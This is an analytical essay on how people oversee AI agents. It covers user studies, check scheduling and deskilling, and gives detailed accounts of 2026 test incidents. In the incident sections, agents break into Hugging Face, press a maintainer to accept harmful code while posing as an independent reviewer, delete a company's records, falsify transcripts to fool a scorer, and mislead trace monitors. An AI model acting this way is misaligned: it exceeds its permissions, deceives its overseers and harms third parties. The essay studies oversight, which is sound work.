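A model that learns from users' interventions also learns from the errors they miss. If the agent makes up a price and the user doesn't notice, that step is recorded as one where "continue" was the correct prediction.

Web users can miss an agent's guesses and assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser agent, to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those users noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, one because they happened to be watching at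 the right moment.

In a later experiment, the researchers added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to the display. Participants who caught an error did so faster, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. But overall accuracy hardly changed (73% without the list, 77% with it), and participants who approved a wrong answer were more confident (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 without the list). They often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A model trained on their behaviour might therefore be least likely to ask for help when a sensible-looking process has produced a wrong answer.

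When users step in over a personal preference, what they do is close to what they should do. Only the user can say whether the brand of toothpaste matters, so her stepping in is good evidence that the agent should have asked. Her behavior is a weaker guide when the agent gets a fact wrong, such as an aquarium's prices, because she may not notice the mistake.

To find out which interventions prevented a failure, researchers could copy the website and let the agent continue from the point where the user stopped it. They could then train a model on the runs that would have failed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raises a related problem with permission requests, arguing that repeated clicks on "allow" are not enough to show that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future.

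### How often should an agent stop for a check?

A designer can work out when a check would save time instead of predicting what users will do. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise five tasks each, such as booking a trip or editing an image. Participants first compared the final screen with what they had asked for. If the result was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the mistake and waited while it redid everything from the faulty step onwards.

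The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, it listed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. In three runs of a cooking game, participants could see that the result was wrong but never found the original mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. Six of the eight participants said that being able to take control left them unsure when to look.

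The researchers' model schedules the checks in advance. As a simplified example, suppose a task has ten 20-second steps, each 90% likely to succeed, and one mistake makes every later step useless. The chance of a mistake in the first five steps is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If there is a mistake, a check after step 5 stops the agent from wasting 100 seconds on the last five. The check therefore saves 41 seconds on average, and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If each step is 99% likely to succeed, the check saves only about five seconds.

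The full model also includes diagnosis time and lets reliability vary between steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. For a 16-step image-editing task, it places a check after nearly every step when reliability is 70% or lower, and only at the end when reliability is 99%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people with a simulated agent. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks. The scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. They increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

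The saving would be smaller in ordinary use, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained a mistake. At the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks only slow those runs down. In their simulations, checking at random points worked almost as well as following the calculated schedule, as long as the number of checks was right.

The model also accounts only for time, but a payment to the wrong person can do far more harm than a few wasted minutes. The researchers therefore suggest exploring compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

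### Checks that people wave through

The schedule assumes that a user who checks a step will recognise a mistake. Once she approves a step, the model assumes everything before it is correct, so if she missed a mistake, she will later look for it in the wrong place. She may also approve a step without reading it, as many developers do with coding agents. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

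Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested oversight on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, using tricks such as boxes ticked in advance. The 22 participants did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, and could object to its actions. They generally stepped in at the first unexpected action and otherwise accepted the agent's choices. They avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often as overseers than when working alone, and two less often. Everyone avoided the other four either way.

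When Operator worked without an overseer, it stopped to ask for confirmation at five of the tricks, the same five that overseers later fell for most often. For example, only a quarter of overseers avoided an unnecessary registration, which several participants regarded as normal for a website. About 11 people faced each trick, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a pause at the right moment does little good if the user can't see anything wrong.

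### Short tasks on a visible screen

The shared tasks in the study by Huq and colleagues took just under two minutes on average, or about 13 seconds a step, which a user can follow. At the same pace, an agent that ran for an hour would take about 270 steps, and few people would watch them all. *PageGuide* (2026) points out that research on when an agent should involve its user, including the work by Zhou and colleagues, largely assumes that the user stays engaged throughout.

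Even a run of a few minutes can be too long to watch. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of agents for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). Ten often watched for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the agent's running account of its work illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Some agents have a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise sensitive actions. Feng, Kim and colleagues warn in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) that users may become complacent or distracted in this mode too.

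Web users could still rely on some of these cues without watching the agent constantly. Software can count repeated actions and alert the user to a loop. A user can also compare the finished result with her instructions, although she will notice an ignored requirement only if the result shows it.

Preferences that people discover only by watching the agent are harder to accommodate, because the user has to see a choice before the agent builds on it. Changing the toothpaste in a shopping basket is easy, but if an agent has booked flights and restaurants around a hotel, a user who dislikes the hotel may have to undo the whole trip. The agent could show her a few hotels before it books anything, but it would need to identify which of its many choices she might care about.

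Handing back control also becomes harder the longer the agent works. After a two-minute task, the user can see what the agent has done and fix one field, but after an hour she may need to reconstruct its work before she can correct it. The agent then has to take account of her changes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) cites research in which the performance of AI reasoning models dropped severely when users interrupted them or changed the problem midway.

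## The agent incidents of 2026: what first gave the problem away

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked real targets on the internet. The runs often lasted many hours, whereas a browser agent filling a shopping basket works on one screen for a few minutes.

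All the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a practice system so that researchers can learn what it might do if misused. The testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But the organisations published enough dates to trace, in most cases, when someone noticed a problem and what they noticed.

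### Four warnings at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for help with a test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes signs of trouble from as early as May.

On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not access left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI's account does not explain how the team noticed this or whom they told.

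On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff that something was probing machines on the research network. They traced the probing to a cybersecurity test and found that the test's agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 5 July, another alert came after the agents overloaded a shared software service and it failed. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

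On 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by internal accounts. OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The alert led OpenAI to the break-in, although the company says the flagged activity had played no part in it.

The staff on call in June noticed a cue, investigated it and understood much of what was happening, but let the run continue. OpenAI does not say why. Probing a network is normal behaviour for an agent in a hacking test, so they could easily have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. The message board should have been harder to explain that way, because the agents were meant to work in isolation.

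They may also have thought that little was at stake. Stopping a test wastes some computing time and causes a delay, so C in the takeover rule is small. But if the staff believed that the agents could not reach the internet, they would have thought L was small too. The team that had seen an agent online in May could have corrected them. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or grasp its importance.

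The responders in July repaired the immediate fault and carried on with the plan, like the fire captain who kept moving his hose up a floor. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge how obvious those signals were at the time, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

### The victim noticed first

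Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, when neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery to an AI system that separates security signals from routine noise. Several signals in Hugging Face's own records of activity on its machines, taken together, revealed the attack.

Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which would be within a few days of the start. It then improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. The attack spread over a weekend, so this change may mean that the weekend had slowed the response, but the company does not confirm it.

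On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected their investigations three days later, when they compared stolen credentials and found one of OpenAI's network addresses in Hugging Face's evidence.

### A student checks the code

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful code change to a public software project and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it.

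AISI first noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its network monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the proposed code change, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

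Someone outside AISI caught the code change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story, credits a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with warning the maintainer. The agent replied that it had left the harmful code in by accident. A second account, controlled by the same agent, then said it had reviewed the change independently and supported it.

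The student did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment, with Anthropic's Claude helping him evaluate it. The code was harmful, and the maintainer rejected the change.

The second account's support added no evidence because it came from the same source as the first. Claude was not a fully independent reviewer either, since Mythos 5 is also a Claude model and the two might share blind spots. The code's behavior when it ran, however, did not depend on either model's opinion.

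Neither account gives the time of the student's warning. He must have given it before AISI stopped the runs, because the agent was still answering him. SC Media also reports that the agent lost an account on GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, after creating harmful projects there. This was another sign that something was wrong. But the account names did not show that the agent belonged to an AISI test, so people outside AISI had no obvious way to alert its overseers.

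### Found in the transcripts

In an alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found them by searching transcripts, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. They worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run.

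An AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for outside investigators. Those transcripts contained another incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed at Anthropic for about seven months.

In one incident disclosed in July, an agent published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, an agent deleted a real company's records. People at the affected organisations could have noticed, but Anthropic's summary does not report whether anyone did. It also gives no dates for these incidents, so the delay before discovery is unclear.

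The table compares what first alerted people in each case. OpenAI and Hugging Face have separate rows because they noticed different things.

| Case | First sign on record | Who or what noticed | Delay | Where the sign came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the break-in | An agent using the message board and the internet | An internal team | About two weeks after the first request for a file | Not stated |
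| Hugging Face | Several related security signals | An AI-assisted detection system | A few days at most | The victim's own systems |
| AISI, the code change | Harmful code in the proposal | An outside student | Not stated; three days at most | The code itself |
| AISI, the test | Data leaving through an anonymity network | General network monitoring | About three days after the activity began | Network records |
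| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Not singled out in the summary | An AI-run search | Not stated | Transcripts |
| Anthropic, January | Not singled out in the summary | A scan of transcripts that the first search had missed | About seven months | Transcripts |

No agent in the table is recorded as alerting its overseer. The closest case was an internal Anthropic model that eventually recognised its targets were real and stopped. The model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, so an overseer could not have relied on it to stop.

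### A warning before the run begins

Some of the most useful information was available before the agents did anything. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them in the company's evaluations. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task ((0.93/198)/(0.07/700)).

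Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason about a task. An overseer with a list of unsolved tasks could have watched runs on those tasks more closely, or removed the tasks from the test. This is a stronger version of the developers' rule about suspiciously long runs, because the overseer can apply it before a run becomes long.

AISI found something similar when a mistake in some of its instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond their task in some runs with correct instructions. An impossible task is therefore a reason to watch an agent closely, but agents still need watching when the task is possible.

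### When a visible failure leaves no time to act

These incidents lasted for days, so earlier notice would have helped. In other cases, the harm is done before anyone can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. It rated an agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in everything the agent contributed, and high if the agent led the work and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

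One type is "no timely intervention", in which people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it before it takes effect. Of the 60 such cases, 54 were among the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and 6 were among the 453 others (about 1%).

In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even an expert watching the screen would have struggled to understand the command and stop the agent in that time. A better cue, which someone could have checked beforehand, was that the agent had far more access to the database than its routine task required.

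Sometimes a person notices in time but the stop control fails. An alignment director at Meta saw an agent begin deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept going, and had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. In the takeover rule, an unreliable stop control lowers r, the chance that stepping in prevents the loss. An overseer can test the control on a harmless task.

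Wang and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how often each failure happens. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. They recommend that incident databases record how much autonomy an agent had and how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm. Neither database they used records these facts, although an investigator would need both to work out when someone could have stepped in.

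### Too much to read

An agent can be opaque even when it leaves a complete record, if the record is too long for anyone to read. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' side in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

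One person spending ten seconds on each message would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read the board. The three investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, and did in hours what would usually take days.

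Using AI to review an agent's work makes investigation practical, but an overseer who reads only the AI's summary can check only the details it includes. An AI-run search also missed the transcripts containing Anthropic's January incident.

To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The first step did not require anyone to understand what an agent was trying to do, only to know that an agent without internet access should not be contacting public addresses. However, it would miss harm an agent did offline.

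### Accounts that remove the reason to look

An overseer who cannot read every step has to rely on a shorter account, often the agent's own explanation, as many developers do when they review code. That explanation can be dishonest. In the AISI incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent denied doing anything wrong and replaced the harmful code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have corrected a mistake. Someone who read only the discussion would have thought the problem was solved.

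Omissions can be harder to spot than false statements. A reader can test an agent's claim that it fixed some code by running the code, but has nothing to test when a sentence is missing, unless they already expected that sentence. In one ordinary case that Wang and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. The cue was that a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Requiring the agent to show the user a list of files before deleting any would have provided that cue in time.

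Even the detailed record may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly thought would read their transcripts. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the record. To be safe, an overseer needs at least one log that the agent cannot change.

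### What a reasoning trace can and cannot show

The agents' reasoning traces could have given the earliest warning in several of these incidents. OpenAI reports that its agents were "highly explicit" in their traces about trying to deceive the scorer. When it later reviewed traces, OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model involved. The company now plans to monitor traces more widely.

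AISI's agent was also more candid in its trace than in public. iTnews quotes a passage from the trace in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real. But AISI's analysis so far is mixed on what the agent understood, because elsewhere it reasoned as if the people it was targeting were part of the test.

A trace can also mislead. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its trace that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic later decided it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from the model's stated beliefs.

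To test whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed nothing was real, the company edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from points within it. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have made more difference.

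Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the earlier part of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The supervising nurse who saw four falling temperatures at once had a similar advantage over the trainee who explained them one at a time. The experiment concerns only one incident, but it suggests that a reviewer should look at the results of an agent's actions before reading its explanation of them.

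An agent's explanation can mislead an automated reviewer too. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read traces after a run, they caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents tested. But Anthropic ran these tests after it knew what had gone wrong, so the monitors may do less well with a new kind of failure.

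The value of a trace therefore depends on whether it contains a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of runs go wrong, and that a warning appears in the traces of 60% of those runs and 1% of the others. A run with a warning then has an 87% chance of being bad, and a run without one still has a 4% chance. If agents come to reveal less, so that only 20% of bad runs contain a warning, a clean trace lowers the risk only from 10% to about 8%. A warning would still be a good reason to stop the agent, but a clean trace would be little reason to let it continue.

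### The incidents nobody noticed

These cases are known because someone eventually checked. Anthropic's January incident might have stayed unknown if staff had not been collecting transcripts for others to examine. The lack of any record of it until August was not evidence that the run had gone well.

Wang and colleagues found that errors people failed to notice before they had further effects made up 25% of low-autonomy incidents but only 16% of high-autonomy ones. This may reflect the same bias. Perhaps the actions of autonomous agents are easier to notice, since a deleted database is more conspicuous than an invented quotation. It is also possible that autonomous agents make more errors that nobody discovers and that therefore never enter an incident database.

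Even reported incidents are easy to miss. The researchers compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with the word "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If the databases collect incidents independently, the total is about 20 × 16/6, or 53, of which the two together list 30. The databases probably draw on many of the same prominent news stories, which would make the true total higher. The method cannot count incidents that could not have entered either database.

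The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Even systematic logs would omit whatever a company's monitors missed. To estimate how much they miss, a company could plant known failures in test runs and count how many its monitors and staff notice, though the estimate would apply only to the kinds of failure someone thought to plant. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

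## Whether experience can still make a cue trustworthy

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses could act on faint signs because they had seen many fires and sick babies, and had usually found out soon after whether they were right. People who oversee AI agents are gaining experience too, but experience does not always produce skill. Two psychologists who had long held opposite views of expert intuition worked out together when experience does produce skill.

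Gary Klein, who led the fire studies, admired what experts could do, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity". Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe what they came to agree on over several years in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

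### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon defined intuition as simply recognition. A cue brings back something stored in the expert's memory, and that memory supplies the answer. A nurse recognizes that a baby is ill in much the same way that anyone recognizes that a friend is tired.

If intuition is recognition, it needs an environment with valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but share prices lack such cues because any public information that predicted a change would already have affected the price. The relationship need not be perfect, since skilled poker players lose many hands but can still learn which bets are good.

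The person must also have had the chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Even an expert may not have had that chance for some situations. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire that has damaged the heat shielding around the building's supports. There may be warning signs, but firefighters have not seen enough such fires to learn them.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease and his predictions kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked".

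Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has met these conditions. Skilled and unskilled hunches both just come to mind, and they feel the same to the person having them. People are often confident because the evidence fits together, even if it is weak, so several poor reports that repeat one another can make a person very sure, as they did on the Vincennes. Kahneman and Klein advise judging a hunch by the environment and by the person's history of learning its rules.

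Some of their support comes from comparing occupations. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. These jobs differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback or predictability. Nurses and doctors appeared in both groups. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning skill at some parts of a job but not others. For example, an auditor who is good at checking what customers owe may be much worse at spotting fraud.

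### Where the two still differed

Some of the differences between Kahneman and Klein affect how far to trust an experienced overseer, although their article is subtitled "A Failure to Disagree" and they describe their sharpest differences as emotional. They had different hunches about how often professional intuition fails. Kahneman was particularly interested in professionals who apply their knowledge to a task it does not fit. Klein stressed that experts notice when a case is unfamiliar, and thought the weather forecasters and engineers he had studied knew their own limits.

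Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about formulas and other formal methods. Kahneman usually saw resistance to these methods as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt their value. Their research traditions define good performance differently. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare people with the best practitioners in their field, while those in Kahneman's compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. A developer could therefore be the best overseer in her company and still do worse than a simple count of warning signs.

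But they agreed that experts can be good at noticing something unusual, even though people are poor at judging where their hunches come from. This supports the fire lieutenant who left the house without knowing what was wrong, but gives less support to an overseer who notices something odd and is immediately sure of the cause.

### Do overseers of AI agents meet the conditions?

Water turns to steam the same way throughout a firefighter's career, but a company may replace an AI model within months, and the new model may fail in different ways. A rule can also go out of date because agents improve. For example, a fixed limit on how long an agent may run soon becomes outdated.

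Other cues lose their value because an agent can produce them whether or not its work is sound. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs that an AI's answer was accurate. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its models on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads well, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The more people relied on polish, the worse a cue it would become. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

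Serious failures are also too rare for most people to learn from. If an agent fails seriously in one in 1,000 runs, a developer has about a 37% chance of seeing no serious failure in her first 1,000 runs (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and by then she may be using a different model. She may also miss the failures that do happen. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find its January incident.

The failures an expert discovers can make a cue look more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 runs fail and a cue appears in 40 of them. She checks every run with the cue, so she finds all 40 of those failures, but she finds only 10 of the other 60. The cue seems to appear in 80% of failures (40 of the 50 she knows about) when it really appears in 40%, because her own checks affect which failures she finds. She could correct the figure by also checking a random sample of runs without the cue.

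However, overseers get a lot of practice. Some heavy users of Claude Code averaged about five sessions a day, or more than 1,500 a year. Many failures also become apparent quickly. A developer who runs her own tests or opens the finished page can often find out within minutes whether she was right to worry.

Knowledge of the subject also stays useful when models change. Someone who can work out the correct sales tax on an invoice can catch a wrong total from any agent. This may help explain why experts rescued a much larger share of their troubled coding sessions than novices did.

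Overseers' expertise is therefore probably fractionated, meaning that they judge some kinds of failure well and others poorly. They get plenty of practice and prompt feedback on common, visible failures, such as an ignored instruction, but little practice or feedback on rare failures that an agent's report conceals. An overseer who correctly spots ignored instructions every day may feel just as sure when judging that a report conceals nothing. Researchers could test this by asking overseers to predict how recorded runs ended and scoring the predictions separately for each type of failure.

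### The same cue at three failure rates

As an agent becomes more reliable, a cue can stop being a good reason to take over even if it stays valid. Suppose a cue appears in 80% of failing runs and 5% of sound ones. The table shows how often it would appear in 10,000 runs at different levels of reliability.

| Share of runs that fail | Failing runs with the cue | Sound runs with the cue | Chance that a run with the cue is failing |
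|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% |

The developer in the opening example should take over when the risk is above 5%. The cue therefore justifies stopping the agent if 10% or 1% of runs fail, but not if 0.1% do. The cutoff is about one failure in 305 runs.

The developer still spots the cue as well as she did before. But she learned it when one run in ten failed, and when she stopped a run because of it, she was right nearly two times in three. If she keeps acting on it after failures fall to one in 1,000, she will stop about 62 sound runs for every failing one. She may then learn to ignore the cue, even in the rare case when the run is failing.

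A 15-minute look is worthwhile at any risk above about 1.3%, so at 1.6% she should still pause the agent and check, even if she doesn't take over. She can also look for more evidence, since a second cue that is equally accurate and independent of the first would raise the estimated risk to about 20%.

Kahneman and Klein recommend using an algorithm for some problems of this kind. Their example is lending, where few borrowers default and a loan officer's impressions are a poor guide. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgments with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and people did better in 8, with no difference in the other 65. One advantage of a formula is that it gives a weak cue the same weight every time. But someone has to build it from similar past cases with known outcomes, and it can go out of date. Both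 are problems with AI agents, because many failures go undiscovered and models change often.

### Skills that fade while the machine works

An overseer who notices a cue in time must still be able to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this becomes harder for people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. When automation fails, the process is usually behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But skills deteriorate without use, and a former expert may have only a beginner's skill when he takes over. He may not know whether something is wrong with the process or he is handling it badly.

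The operators of Bainbridge's time had learned by running plants by hand, and she was concerned that later generations would not have this experience. The same could happen in software, where many of the people who now catch agents' mistakes learned by writing code themselves.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. They also can't get the same feel by watching, because people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge observed that making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

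Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of the evidence they cite is indirect. In one study, people who wrote essays with an AI model had reduced brain connectivity. That does not show that they had become worse at supervising, and the change may not have lasted.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while keeping track of a plan already under way. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it does not show that people get worse at it over time.

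They also cite a more direct measurement from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

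The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It is hard to know how much of this drop was due to lost skill. The number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than before the centres had the system. Either the doctors' performance had fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had lowered detection both with and without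 the AI.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a system that pointed things out. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the results a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. The cause matters because a reminder might be enough to restore attention, while rebuilding a lost skill takes practice.

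*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that a person who always hands over the same type of task first could lose that skill while keeping the rest. For a developer, that task might be writing tests, which is also one of her best ways to check an agent's work.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. Neither paper tests how much practice is enough. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to step in.

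### Learning from experts' judgments

People can also practise on incidents that happened to someone else. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a method that Klein and others later turned into ShadowBox training. Trainees read a realistic scenario that pauses at several points. At each pause, they rank a few options, such as which cue to watch or what to do next, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. They learn mainly by working out what the experts noticed that they missed.

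*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes three trials that scored trainees on how closely they agreed with experts. Hintze used his own scoring scale, while the two military trials counted how often a trainee's first choice matched the expert panel's.

| Trainees | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 newly promoted fire officers | Four scenarios in a day; about half the officers saw the experts' answers | On the last scenario, 86.9 with the experts' answers and 73.6 without |
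| About 60 Marines | Four scenarios in three hours; about half the Marines saw the experts' answers | On the last scenario, 59% with the experts' answers and 44% without |
| 30 new army officers | Four scenarios on a tablet in under an hour; all saw the experts' answers | From 48% on the first scenario to 58% on the last |

The trial with Marines is the most convincing, because the researchers had a comparison group and varied the order of the scenarios. Between the first and last scenarios, 20 of the 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers improved, compared with 14 of the 31 who didn't see them. The army officers had no comparison group and all worked through the scenarios in the same order, so the last scenario may simply have been easier.

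But trainees who agree with experts may not perform well. The military scenarios concerned encounters with civilians, and the researchers excluded five of the original eight experts because their answers did not reflect the aim of gaining civilians' trust. The trainees were therefore learning the outlook of three people selected for having it. The trials cannot show whether that outlook is a good one, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they do not know how the scores translate to performance on the job.

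ShadowBox, which sells training in this method, writes in *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* that it rarely explains the RPD model to trainees, because people improve through experience and reflection on actual decisions.

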